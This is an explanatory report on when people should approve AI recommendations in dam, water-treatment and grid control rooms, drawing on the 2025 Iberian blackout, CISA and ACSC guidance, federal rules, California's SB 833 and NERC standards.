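# Human review of AI recommendations in water and power operations

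## How water and power systems are run, and where AI advice enters

In human review of AI recommendations, a person checks a learned model's output before any equipment acts on it. In water and power systems, the model might forecast how fast a river will rise, propose how much water a dam should release, or suggest which transmission line to switch off. An AI recommendation is any forecast, ranking or proposed action from such a model, and it has no effect until a person or another system acts on it. The operator is the person on shift who controls the dam, plant or grid, and the utility is the company or agency that runs it. Operators worked with instruments, written rules and forecasts long before learned models arrived, and AI advice enters that routine at particular points.

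### What an operator decides in a shift

The main decision at a dam is how much water to release and when. A control room operator at Yuba Water, a California agency with hydroelectric plants, describes watching screens, gauges and alarms for water levels, the flows the plant must maintain and the power going to the grid, while staying in touch with grid dispatchers and maintenance crews. Releases can be timed days ahead. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Powerplant Control Room Operators* (2015) gives the example of scheduling generation hour by hour so that water from the turbines reaches an irrigator 300 miles downstream two days later.

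Often one person decides how much water a dam releases and another moves the gates. The Mississippi State Personnel Board describes a dam operator who opens or closes the gates to hold a prescribed rate. At the US Army Corps of Engineers, which runs many American flood-control dams, district offices decide the rate. Sauret (2021), in *How water management works, all day, every day*, interviewed the head of water management in the Corps' Pittsburgh district. That unit has someone on duty every day and makes daily decisions about its 16 reservoirs.

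The choice is hard because a reservoir needs empty space to protect against floods and stored water to protect against drought, and the same space can't serve both purposes at once. Adelmann (2026), in *When the Water Rises*, gives the levels for Canyon Lake in Texas. The lake stores water for purposes such as supply and recreation up to 909 feet above sea level. The Corps normally keeps the space from 909 to 943 feet empty to catch floods. Water runs over the spillway above 943 feet, and the top of the dam is at 974 feet. In July 2026, one storm system raised the lake by more than 21 feet in five days, to about 910 feet. The lake had been low for over four years, so nearly all of that water refilled the ordinary storage. If the lake had been at 909 feet when the rain began, the same water would have gone into the flood space or down the river.

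Each dam has an approved water control manual that sets how much water the dam may store or release, and when. Pittsburgh's reservoirs also have guide curves, which give a target water level for each part of the year. The targets drop in winter to leave room for spring rain and snowmelt, and rise in summer to hold water for the dry months.

Many such rules date from a time when storm forecasts were too poor to rely on. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*, from the research centre CW3E at the University of California San Diego, describes a newer approach that the centre has developed with public agencies since 2014. Operators release water before a forecast storm and keep more when the forecast is dry, as at Lake Mendocino in northern California. They can use a forecast this way whether it comes from a physical weather model or one learned from data.

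The operator of a water treatment plant makes different decisions, mostly about chemicals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Water and Wastewater Treatment Plant and System Operators* lists the duties as adding disinfectants such as chlorine, reading meters, testing samples, and reporting results to regulators. Operators must also be able to run the equipment by hand when a power failure or electrical fault stops the automatic controls. They regularly choose the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle out. Too little leaves the water cloudy, and the right amount changes whenever a storm muddies the source.

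In a transmission control room, operators direct electricity from power stations to the substations that serve towns and factories. They work 8- or 12-hour shifts, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*. They operate circuit breakers, which are large switches that can interrupt a line's current, and they issue switching orders that route power around equipment in need of repair. They also respond when a line or transformer fails. The power that the lost line carried moves at once to its neighbours, and if those overload and disconnect too, the failure can cascade across the network. The California ISO's *Control center modernization is enhancing reliability* gives wildfires as one cause of such losses. (An ISO, or independent system operator, runs a regional grid without owning its lines.)

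A reservoir can hold surplus water for months, but the wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. When people draw more power than the generators are producing, the difference comes from the motion of the spinning machines, which slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls with them. When supply exceeds demand, the frequency rises. *Energy explained*, from Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), compares this to driving a car on a hill, pressing the accelerator on the way up and easing off on the way down. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, or cycles per second. NESO's *What is frequency?* explains that the control room must routinely keep within 0.5 hertz of that figure and aims to stay within 0.2.

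Second-by-second balancing works only if roughly the right power stations are already running, so the work starts early. NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?* describes a demand forecasting team that gives the control room its estimate more than 24 hours ahead, and shifts that then work roughly 24, 12 and 4 hours ahead. A bad early forecast leaves the operator on duty with fewer options.

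### How an order becomes a moved gate

The computers and devices that monitor and move physical equipment are called operational technology. For example, to release more water from a dam, an operator types a new gate position on a screen. Supervisory software, usually SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), sends the command to a small industrial computer beside the gate. This local controller starts the motor and stops it when a sensor shows that the gate has reached the target position. The controller then sends the new position back to the screen, and a river gauge downstream shows whether the flow changed as expected.

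Operators open a breaker in much the same way. The operator selects it on a diagram of the network, the command goes to a controller at the substation, and a mechanism there pulls the contacts apart. In some places, the operator still phones a worker on site to open it.

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes three ways to set up such a system. In manual mode, people control everything. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings, and in a closed loop, it uses measurements of the result to correct its next action. The gate controller above is a small closed loop inside a larger process that a person directs. NIST also recommends that a system be able to step down in an emergency from full to partial automation and then to none, which assumes that someone on shift can still do the work.

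Engineers commonly sort this equipment into levels using the Purdue Model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, used the model in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to show where AI is or might be used.

| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI listed by CISA and ASD's ACSC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, motors, valves | Source of data for training models |
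| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens for one process | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Systems for a whole site, including data archives | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for workflow and data analysis |

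The level of an output matters more to a reviewer than how sophisticated the model is. An output at level 3 usually appears on a screen and someone has to act on it, whereas a much simpler model at level 1 can change what a machine does before anyone has seen the output.

### Four kinds of automation

Utilities and vendors use the term "AI" for very different systems. CISA and ASD's ACSC define it broadly enough to include fixed rules, though their guidance focuses on learned models. A reviewer needs to know which of four kinds of system produced an output, because each kind fails in different ways.

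Fixed protection logic is the oldest form of automation in these systems. A protective relay trips a breaker when the current passes a threshold that an engineer chose. Safety systems in a treatment plant can stop a pump or close a valve in the same way. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can test the rule before they install it. The logic has to work within a fraction of a second, and no one approves individual trips.

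Conventional optimisation searches for the best plan under stated limits. The Texas grid operator ERCOT uses security-constrained economic dispatch, which calculates the cheapest output for each generator while keeping power flows on the lines within limits. The calculation isn't trained on examples, and an engineer can check its equations. Its weak point is wrong input data, to which staff traced most anomalies in market prices in ERCOT's August 2025 review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. Some of these data problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

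In control rooms, learned models are best established in forecasting. ERCOT has built one tool that predicts how much charge the batteries on its system will hold and another that predicts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both cover the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps, with an update every hour. The main forecast is an average over seven models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. This addition reflects a common weakness of learned models, which are less reliable in rare conditions unlike those in their training data, when operators most need help.

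Language-model assistants are the newest tools, and their deployment is more tentative. ERCOT listed them only as a possibility in 2025, while California ISO began a pilot that year with the software company OATI. According to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, the tool helps staff vet the many requests to take lines and generators out of service for maintenance. An operator might ask which requests could limit a certain transmission path tomorrow. The software retrieves past requests and operating procedures, and the language model writes an answer that cites them. It can also flag anomalies in a new request and recommend next steps, but operators make the final decision. In Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, one of the people involved says the aim is to improve how operators work and that "we're not really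 doing predictions here". Mainzer (2025), in *California ISO 2025 year in review*, counts the pilot among the year's completed control-centre upgrades, which shows that it ran but not how often its advice was right.

Unlike an assistant, an agent can start actions as well as answer questions. The California tool contains several agents, but they work together on an answer, and the operator still receives only advice. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, since they can produce plausible but false information. Water Online's *AI Is Already Entering The Water Sector*, from September 2026, describes a water industry that faces both inflated promises for generative AI and serious warnings about connecting agents to critical infrastructure, and says neither extreme is much help to a utility deciding what to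 do now.

### Approving and watching

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the model's output goes to a person, who must approve it before anything happens. In a human-over-the-loop arrangement, the output goes straight to the system, which acts on it while a person watches and can intervene. The same model may be used in either arrangement.

At a conventional water treatment plant, the operator sets the coagulant dose by running a laboratory test and consulting a reference table, then checks the water afterwards (Shin 2025, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*). Responding to a sudden change in water quality takes more than 30 minutes. K-water, South Korea's public water company, uses a model to predict the dose instead. Sensors measure the incoming water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and electrical conductivity. Software assigns the water to one of ten types, such as heavy rainfall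 or excessive algae, and predicts the dose for that type. K-water sends the predicted dose straight to the dosing equipment and corrects it automatically from later measurements, so the human is over the loop. The human would be in the loop if the plant waited for an operator to approve the dose.

The speed of the process helps explain the choice. K-water's models run every one to five minutes, so an operator who had to approve every new dose would make between 144 and 720 decisions in a 12-hour shift, for one of the plant's eight processes.

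Outside visitors describe the same arrangement. After visiting K-water's Hwaseong plant, A1-HRD (2025), a network of Asian water utilities, reported that human involvement in the calculated doses was minimal, though the plant still had 25 employees in four-person teams. The American Water Works Association (AWWA) reported that AI runs the inlet valves, dosing, filtration and energy use there. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* gives a target of 43 plants for the system, and Shin's slides present all 43 as established by October 2025. Some functions in these plants are not automatic. When the maintenance software detects a failing motor, it sends staff an alert with a suggested cause.

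Shin credits the first trial with a measured 4 percent cut in chemical use and describes the result as "zero human error". That phrase mostly means that people no longer set the dose, and Shin does not report how many doses the model got wrong.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise utilities to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI does control equipment, they recommend safety thresholds and independent sensors that prompt a person to intervene, and a way to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

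Forecasts fit the two definitions less well because there is often nothing to approve. Staff at ERCOT can read the battery forecast and base a decision partly on it. A person has then authorised the final action, but may never have considered whether the forecast was any good.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking enough, either by following a wrong recommendation or by overlooking a problem the system failed to detect. It can affect people who approve recommendations as well as those who monitor the system, and experimenters have measured how often people miss errors because of it.

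## Deciding which recommendations need a person's approval

People miss some errors even when they check every recommendation, and they can check only a limited number in a shift. A utility therefore has to choose where to focus its reviewers' attention. The strictest option, called human-in-the-loop, requires a person to approve a recommendation before it is carried out. A looser option, called human-over-the-loop, has a person supervise the system. With periodic review, the system acts and staff go through its record afterwards, perhaps once a week.

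Periodic review finds errors after they have happened, so it can only prevent similar ones later. That is good enough for frequent, small decisions whose mistakes show up in later measurements. It would suit ERCOT's battery forecast, because staff can compare each prediction with the charge the batteries actually held.

A utility should set approval requirements for each type of decision rather than once for a whole model. For example, a treatment plant could let its software adjust the coagulant dose by a few percent without approval but require an operator to approve any larger change.

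### Consequence and reversibility

The consequence of a decision here means the worst plausible result if the recommendation is wrong and nobody notices. In a worked example from CISA and ASD's ACSC, a model predicts failures of an industrial generator, and the main risk is that staff replace equipment too early. A bad release from a dam can flood people downstream or, in a dry year, waste water that a town was counting on.

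Reversibility is harder to judge because it can depend on the direction of the action. An operator can't put released water back in the reservoir, but can reverse a decision to hold water by opening the gates later, as long as there is still time to make room before the flood. If making that room takes three days, the decision to hold becomes irreversible three days before the flood arrives.

An operator can often close a grid breaker again soon after opening it, but the effects of the switching may last much longer. After the blackout of 28 April 2025, parts of Spain had no power for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

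Requiring a person's approval before action is easiest to justify when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. When a mistake would be minor and the next measurement would correct it, supervision or periodic review is usually enough. The choice is harder when the consequences would be serious and irreversible but there is almost no time to think.

### The time test

A person can review a recommendation before it takes effect only if:

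time to notice + time to analyse + time to confirm + time to execute < time available

The time available runs from when the recommendation appears to the last moment when acting on it still helps. Analysis means comparing the recommendation with other information. Confirmation covers any second signature or phone call, and execution includes the movement of the equipment. The durations in the next two examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

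Suppose a model recommends at 6 a.m. on Monday that a dam start releasing water at 6 a.m. on Wednesday, ahead of a storm. The duty engineer sees this within an hour and spends six hours comparing it with other forecasts. Getting a decision from the office that sets releases and warning people downstream takes another twelve hours, and moving the gates takes one more. These steps take 20 of the 48 hours available, which leaves ample time for a person to review the recommendation. The engineer could wait for newer forecasts, as long as the review starts by 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

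A line overload leaves much less time for review. Suppose a line is overloaded but can safely stay that way for 15 minutes, and a model recommends switching another line to redirect some of the power. The operator takes one minute to notice, two to confirm the plan with a colleague and two to carry it out, which leaves ten for analysis. Operators check such a step with contingency analysis, which simulates whether the grid would stay within its limits if a given line or generator failed. These tools tend to run every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American electricity research institute.

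If the operator waits 5 minutes for the next result, the whole review takes 10 minutes, which is within the 15-minute limit. A 10-minute wait uses all 15 minutes, and a 15-minute wait exceeds the limit. There can therefore be time to review a recommendation in one control room but not to review the same recommendation in another. Some tools let the operator start a run on demand, which may make review possible more cheaply than hiring more reviewers.

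An operator who rejects a recommendation needs enough time to carry out an alternative. With the 5-minute wait, an operator who rejects it after eight minutes has seven left, but analysing, confirming and carrying out an alternative would take nine. Unless the control room has a fallback ready, the operator has a strong reason to accept the model's recommendation, whatever it is.

A protective relay and its breaker typically disconnect a short-circuited line in about a tenth of a second. A person takes longer than that to react to a light coming on, so the human review has to come earlier, when an engineer checks the setting at which the relay will trip. If a utility ever gave a learned model a job this fast, people could approve limits on its actions, but not each action.

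### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

In the minutes before the blackout of 28 April 2025, operators in Spain had equipment that could have countered a dangerous rise in voltage, but not enough time to connect it. The official account is the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Its 49-member panel did not identify AI as a cause, but the case is relevant here because investigators timed the collapse to the second.

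Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the network. Too much voltage damages equipment, so power stations disconnect automatically when it passes a set level. The Spanish stations that disconnected had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection raised it further for the rest. The first and last times below come from Power Magazine's account of the final report, and the others come from ENTSO-E.

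| Time | Seconds since the rise began | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltage begins to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | Granada loses 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | Badajoz loses 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | 77 | Several other areas start to lose a further 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
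| 12:33:21 | 81 | Spain has lost all its alternating-current links to France and Morocco |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The equipment was a set of shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage when an operator connects them to the grid. At 12:32, Spain was using about 58 percent of its shunt reactor capacity. Operators switched the reactors by hand, and ENTSO-E found that they could not connect the rest in time.

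The rise lasted 57 seconds before the first large loss of generation. A contingency analysis that runs every five minutes might not have produced a result in that time, let alone left an operator time to read, discuss and act on it. Even an operator who guessed the right response immediately would have had to switch many reactors in under a minute.

Some of those reactors had been in use shortly before. In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the network. The voltage dipped during these swings, so operators took reactors off. To calm the swings, they also reduced exports and brought lines back into service, which raised the voltage. EPRI counted 17 reactors switched out, five lines switched in and two changes to a direct-current link within ten minutes. Over the whole morning, it counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected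 voltage.

At that pace, a person can approve each step and still lose track of the grid's overall condition. By the time an analysis tool produces its results, the operators may have moved the grid out of the state those results describe, and they may not know that the grid has become fragile. Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish companies that own power stations, paid for EPRI's review, so its criticism of the grid operator deserves some caution, but its point about the speed of the tools holds regardless of who was at fault.

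Approving a response in advance saves time, but the response may fail in situations its planners didn't consider. Before the Iberian blackout, operators countered swings on the grid with measures that the French and Spanish grid operators had already agreed. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* points out that these measures calmed the swings but made the high voltage worse. According to Power Magazine, the automatic emergency plans then disconnected customers as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, and the collapse continued.

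The panel recommended automatic control of shunt reactors. This requires only fixed logic of the kind in a protective relay, not AI. The French grid operator already automates about half of its comparable equipment, and in Sweden in 2022, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession during a long fault and helped prevent a collapse, according to EPRI.

People did have time to review other decisions that affected the outcome. The voltage first varied significantly at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. The night before, a generator had become unavailable, and nobody replaced it. By EPRI's count, the schedule for 28 April had the fewest voltage-controlling units of any day in 2025. A planner could have spent several hours questioning that schedule. When a decision has to be made too quickly for a person to review it, it is worth looking for an earlier decision that a person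 would have time to review.

### What the guidance and rules ask for

In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners issued guidance on AI in operational technology. It separates passive AI, which only makes recommendations, from active AI, which directly influences control. For passive AI, it suggests feeding recommendations into the utility's existing change management process, in which staff propose, assess, approve and record a change to equipment or settings before anyone makes it. The advantage is that the utility already knows who must approve each change. But the process may take days, so it suits a maintenance recommendation or a new control setting better than a response to an overloaded line.

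In voluntary guidance, the agencies urge more caution with active AI and want language models kept out of safety decisions altogether. They also recommend logging a model's actions under its own identity, separate from that of any person or ordinary machine. Without such a log, periodic review is hardly possible, because nobody can tell afterwards whether the model or the operator took an action.

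US federal agencies have binding instructions in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. According to AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the memorandum applies primarily to government and not to private companies. It still covers a good deal of water and power operations, because the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation run many large dams.

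Agencies have extra duties when they use "high-impact" AI. According to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*, AI is high-impact when its output is the primary basis for a decision that significantly affects critical infrastructure, public safety, or certain other areas. The federal government classes dams and energy systems as critical infrastructure.

Federal agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when it is put to certain uses. According to FairNow, which sells software for AI compliance, these include control systems for critical infrastructure. *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies*, from the law firm PilieroMazza, also lists movements of industrial equipment that could cause significant injury, which could plausibly include those of a spillway gate. AI that controls a federal dam or power grid is therefore presumed to be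 high-impact.

AI that only advises is harder to classify because the definition uses the words "primary basis". If operators normally adopt a model's release figure, the model probably fits the definition. A rainfall forecast that engineers weigh against four others may not. An agency has to find out how its staff use the output, because the vendor's description alone isn't enough to decide.

Agencies must test high-impact AI before deployment, assess its impact, keep it under human oversight, monitor it continuously and provide a way to appeal, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. At the National Archives, for example, the chief AI officer may waive a requirement only in exceptional circumstances, with a written finding that following it would increase risk or impede critical operations.

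Agencies must also list their uses of AI in an annual inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report each high-impact use individually. An outsider who wants to know whether a federal dam or power agency uses AI in operations can start with the inventory, but its contents depend on how each agency classifies its own systems.

Counts of high-risk AI can mislead because they depend on how systems are classified. When California's Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies about "high-risk automated decision systems", all 198 that replied reported none. *SB 833* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill discussed below, calls that hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in infrastructure. Part of the reason may be the definition, which concerned decisions with legal or similar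 effects, such as access to housing or credit. An official could honestly leave out a model that forecasts river flow. Similarly, a federal inventory that lists no high-impact AI at dams could mean that no dam uses any, or that someone classified it differently.

The EU AI Act instead requires that people be able to intervene in high-risk AI systems, but not that they approve each action in advance. These systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must design them so that the people in charge can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override their output, and stop them.

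Much will depend on what counts as a safety component. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent a burst main would probably count, but one that schedules releases to earn more from hydropower might not, even though a bad schedule could leave a reservoir too full before a storm. An amendment has postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

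### California's SB 833

California came close to adopting a much stricter rule in SB 833, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. The last version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025), would have required state agencies that used AI to operate or manage critical infrastructure to have a person monitor the AI in real time. A person would also have had to review and approve "any plan or action" the AI proposed before anyone carried it out. The bill covered dams, energy, and water and wastewater systems, among other sectors.

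Each agency would have had to put at least one employee in charge of this oversight. That employee would have taken annual training and assessed the AI's performance and risks, the agency's compliance, and any changes the oversight needed.

The exception changed as the bill moved through the legislature. An early version exempted existing systems if human oversight would cause "an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". This exemption resembled the time test but required nothing in place of approval. In the July 2025 version, the employee in charge of oversight could decide that prior approval was "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system". The agency would then have had to review the AI's actions periodically instead, and the duty to monitor in real time would have remained.

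The later exception is better in that some checking always continues, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection welcomed the flexibility it gave agencies. But it is also easier to abuse, because the agency's own employee decides whether it applies and the bill gave no measure of disruption. The exception also depended on disruption to the AI system, while the public cares about disruption to the water or power supply. Almost any approval step disrupts software built to run without one.

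An agency could apply the time test here. To claim the exception, it would record how long each step of the review takes, how much time the decision allows, and what fixed limits apply to the AI when nobody approves its actions. An auditor could then compare those figures with the control room's logs. If a dam operator called approval disruptive for a release planned two days ahead, the auditor would see at once that the claim was weak.

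The bill's duties applied only to state agencies, so they would not have covered either of the examples that analysts for the legislature cited. One was the outage tool at California ISO, a nonprofit corporation. The other was a document-search assistant that PG&E, a private company, was introducing at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The bill would have covered the Department of Water Resources, which runs Oroville Dam, if the department used AI to operate the dam.

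The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 on 3 June 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee approved it 15 to 0 in July. In August 2025, the Assembly's appropriations committee put it on its suspense file, a holding list for expensive bills. The committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, which left it no realistic way to reach a final vote before the two-year session ended.

In May 2025, the Department of Technology expected to spend about $933,000 a year on training and tracking. By August, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 833* (2025), it expected to need $1.8 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year afterwards. The Office of Emergency Services put its costs at $4.6 million and then $2.6 million a year, for six full-time staff and monitoring software. The committee's analyst thought the total for all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a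 year.

These figures are rough. CAL FIRE, the state fire agency, told the committee that people already oversaw its AI tools, but it couldn't say what that cost. The total also depends on how many agencies use AI this way, which the state doesn't reliably know.

### Whether to make approval mandatory

Sen. Jerry McNerney argued that his bill was needed because California has no standard approach to human oversight of AI in infrastructure, so practice varies by sector. In his office's *Senate Approves McNerney's Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, he called a human in the loop a "commonsense" safeguard. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that one serious accident would cost far more than the oversight. CISA and ASD's ACSC add that operators who keep making decisions stay in practice for when the AI fails.

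A mandatory rule also protects review from commercial pressure. If a utility can skip approval whenever it is short of staff, it will be tempted to do so during a storm or a heatwave, when conditions are unusual and a learned model is least reliable.

TechNet, a technology industry group, led the recorded opposition to SB 833. Its quoted objections concerned confidential information in a proposed system for reporting AI incidents, and had little to do with which recommendations need a person's approval. McNerney removed that system from the bill in July 2025. The more serious objections to mandatory approval are based on how control rooms work.

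One objection to requiring approval is that it causes delay. The Iberian blackout shows that manual switching can be too slow for a fast rise in voltage, and a rule that required approval for every such action would make some accidents worse. But this objection applies only when a person has too little time to review the decision, so it doesn't rule out requiring approval for a reservoir release two days ahead.

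The number of approvals can also be a problem. If all eight processes in a K-water plant needed approval as often as the coagulant dose might, the staff on a 12-hour shift would face up to 5,760 decisions. At that rate, a team of four sharing the work equally would have 30 seconds for each decision, with no breaks or other duties, and would soon be approving by habit. An operator could instead approve a permitted range for each dose at the start of the shift, and the software would then request approval only for doses outside that range.

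The cost objection is hard to weigh because the appropriations analysis estimated what oversight would cost but put no figure on the accidents it might prevent. For high-consequence decisions that arise a few times a day, the extra staff time is probably small, since someone already makes those decisions. More of the expense is in training, software and annual assessments, which a small utility could find harder to afford than a state agency.

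People can comply with any rule in form only, but the risk is greater with approvals because the log looks the same whether the operator spent ten minutes on a recommendation or one second. SB 833 would have required agencies to assess the AI's performance and their own compliance every year, but not to measure the catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject or correct. An agency could therefore have met every duty in the bill even if its reviewers caught no wrong recommendations.

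On balance, there is a good case for requiring a person's approval for decisions that are serious, hard to undo and slow enough to pass the time test, provided the utility must also show that its reviewers catch errors. For faster decisions, requiring people to approve the limits and test the automatic response in advance would do more good.

Even then, the person who approves a recommendation must be free to choose something else. EPRI listened to recordings of calls from the Spanish control room on the day of the blackout. The operators knew the south had too few generators that could control voltage, and they cited the market's order of dispatch, which ranks power stations by price, as an obstacle to getting more. Nobody in the recordings discussed whether the operators had the authority to depart from that ranking.

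## Who may approve, and who answers for the decision

At a dam, the authority to reject an AI recommendation and choose another action comes mostly from the water control manual. On the North American grid, it comes from mandatory standards that set who may give orders and who must follow them.

### The chain of command at a Corps dam

In a Corps district office, the water manager sets a dam's releases within the limits of the dam's manual. A division, which is a regional headquarters, oversees several districts.

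District staff also have to keep the manuals up to date. The federal regulation 33 CFR 222.5, reproduced by FindLaw, requires them to be professionally qualified in the technical areas involved. Once they rely on a forecasting model, those areas could reasonably include the model.

Many water control manuals are out of date. *Application of forecast‐informed reservoir operations at US Army Corps of Engineers dams* (Forbis and Ly, 2025) notes that they can be decades old and may not reflect changes in the river basin or the best modern forecasts. Corps officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they reviewed some manuals informally and had revised a few of those, but GAO's *Additional Steps Needed for Review and Revision of Water Control Manuals* (2016) reports that the extent of this work was unclear because the Corps did not document or track it. An AI trained on recent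 data may therefore recommend a sensible release that an old manual doesn't allow, and the water manager has no authority to approve that release alone.

Authority can also be divided at a single lake. At Lake Mendocino in California, the Corps manages the flood space and a local agency, Sonoma Water, manages the water stored for supply, according to Coleman (2019), in *The Corps approves major deviation for Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations effort*. Who must approve a release could therefore depend on how full the lake is, so an AI tool that proposes a release should show which part of the storage the water would come from. The Corps also regulates the flood space at some dams it doesn't own, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *33 C.F.R. § 208.11*. At those dams, the owner's staff may run the model and move the gates, but they can't change the flood rules.

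### Asking to depart from a manual

A deviation is permission to depart from a water control manual for a stated time and purpose. The Corps treats it as minor or major depending on how far it departs from the manual and how much risk it adds. Holding a lake slightly below its target for a few days while a crew repairs a boat ramp would be a typical minor deviation. The request includes the reason for the change and its expected effects on flood risk and the dam's other purposes. A major deviation needs much more evidence.

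One major deviation was at Lake Mendocino. In 2018, a committee of federal, state and local agencies and researchers asked to deviate from the lake's flood rules by 10 percent. Coleman reports that their supporting study showed forecasts could give water managers enough warning to decide whether to keep or release the extra water. The Corps' South Pacific Division approved the request in January 2019, letting the lake hold up to 3.8 billion gallons more during the rainy season, enough to supply about 97,000 people for a year.

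The division approved a range of choices in advance, and the lake's operators still had to decide what to do before each storm. This is a useful model for AI advice, because an outside body can examine the evidence for a range without reviewing every water release.

But the process was slow. The committee filed its request in 2018, and approval came well into the next year's rainy season. Nobody could obtain a major deviation in the two days between a forecast and a storm. If a utility expects its AI to recommend departures from the manual, it needs to get permission before the season starts. In an emergency, such as when someone is drowning or a gate fails, staff can act at once and report the deviation afterwards.

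### What the Corps lets a forecast decide

A release within the manual's limits can still raise a question about timing if the expected water has not arrived. In May 2016, the Corps added a sentence on this to ER 1110-2-240, its regulation on water control. The added sentence allows staff to use forecasts to plan future operations, but releases should follow the manual's plan based on observed conditions "to the extent practicable".

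A water manager can therefore use an AI forecast to call in extra staff, warn people downstream or get the gates ready. Opening the gates because of rain that hasn't fallen is harder to justify. The regulation leaves some room for that, but how much is unclear. According to a July 2026 presentation on the Corps' joint work with CW3E, the 2016 change permitted the use of forecasts but did not define how to use them.

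Congress has since required the Corps, in section 1162 of the Water Resources Development Act of 2024, to include forecast-informed operation, as far as practicable, whenever it updates a manual. The requirement covers dams that the Corps built, owns or operates and some others whose flood rules it sets. An old manual stays in force until the update, which may be years away. The Corps' preparatory studies are optional. The shortest version takes about two years and the full version about four.

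The revised Lake Mendocino manual of October 2025 was the first to include this flexibility, and it gives the water manager discretion over a defined band of storage. Neither the 2016 sentence nor the 2024 provision distinguishes between forecasts from learned models and forecasts from physics-based models. Under both, the authority to act on an AI forecast depends on the dam's manual.

### Who gives orders on the grid

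The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops and enforces mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. In these standards, a transmission operator is the organisation that runs the lines in an area, and a system operator is the person at the control desk. A reliability coordinator oversees a wider region and can give orders to the transmission operators in it. A balancing authority keeps supply and demand matched.

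Standard PER-003 requires the organisations it covers to staff their real-time desks with system operators who hold a valid NERC certificate. An engineer who understands the AI model but has no certificate can advise the operators but can't run the desk.

The main rules on authority are in IRO-001-4, which covers reliability coordinators, and NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6). Neither standard spells out the consequences for AI advice, so the last column of the table gives the likely ones.

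| Requirement | What it demands | Likely consequence for AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| IRO-001-4, R1 to R3 | The reliability coordinator acts, or issues operating instructions, to protect its region. Recipients comply or report that they can't. | A transmission operator can't set an instruction aside because its own AI prefers another plan. |
| TOP-001-6, R1 | The transmission operator does the same in its own area. | The duty to act applies whether or not a model has recommended anything. |
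| TOP-001-6, R3 and R4 | Power stations, local distributors and balancing authorities comply with the transmission operator, with limited exceptions, and report any inability. | A refusal needs one of the listed grounds. |
| TOP-001-6, R13 | Someone assesses the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. | Advice can arrive when the last full assessment is almost half an hour old. |
| TOP-001-6, R16 | System operators have authority to approve planned outages of monitoring and assessment tools. | If the AI counts as such a tool, its vendor needs the desk's agreement before taking it offline for an update. |
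| TOP-001-6, R18 | Where operating limits differ, the strictest applies. | A more generous limit from an AI doesn't replace the stricter one. |

The exceptions in R3 cover orders that are physically impossible or that would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. If a transmission operator tells a power station to cut its output by 100 megawatts, the station has to comply even if its AI predicts that the cut is unnecessary. If the AI instead warns that the cut would damage a turbine, the station may have grounds to refuse, but NERC expects it to show which requirement the order would have violated. The AI's prediction isn't enough, so the station's staff would need to check the turbine's documented limits.

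### Three-part communication

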